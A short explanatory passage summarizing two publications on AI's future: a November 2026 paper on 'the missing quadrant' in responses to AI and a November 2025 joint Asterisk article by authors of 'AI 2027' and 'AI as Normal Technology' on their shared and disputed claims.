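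In November 2026 they and Rishi Bommasani published "The missing quadrant in responses to AI", which does the same kind of mixing after another 19 months of progress. They now take seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research, but don't assume that this automation will end in superintelligence. They expect AI's abilities to keep growing fast, and faster on tasks whose answers a computer can check than on open-ended ones, but still think people and organizations will determine how quickly life changes. They also urge reform of institutions and more work on resilience. A reader could easily accept the distinction between checkable and open-ended tasks but reject the conclusion, for example by pointing out that much AI research consists of tasks with a score to improve.

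In November 2025 several people who wrote "AI 2027" or "AI as Normal Technology" published a joint article in *Asterisk* that tried to separate the claims they shared from those they disputed. They still disagreed about how soon AI might match humans at nearly everything. But they agreed that such an AI, if it came soon, would not be a normal technology, that nobody has solved alignment, and that governments should require more transparency from AI companies.
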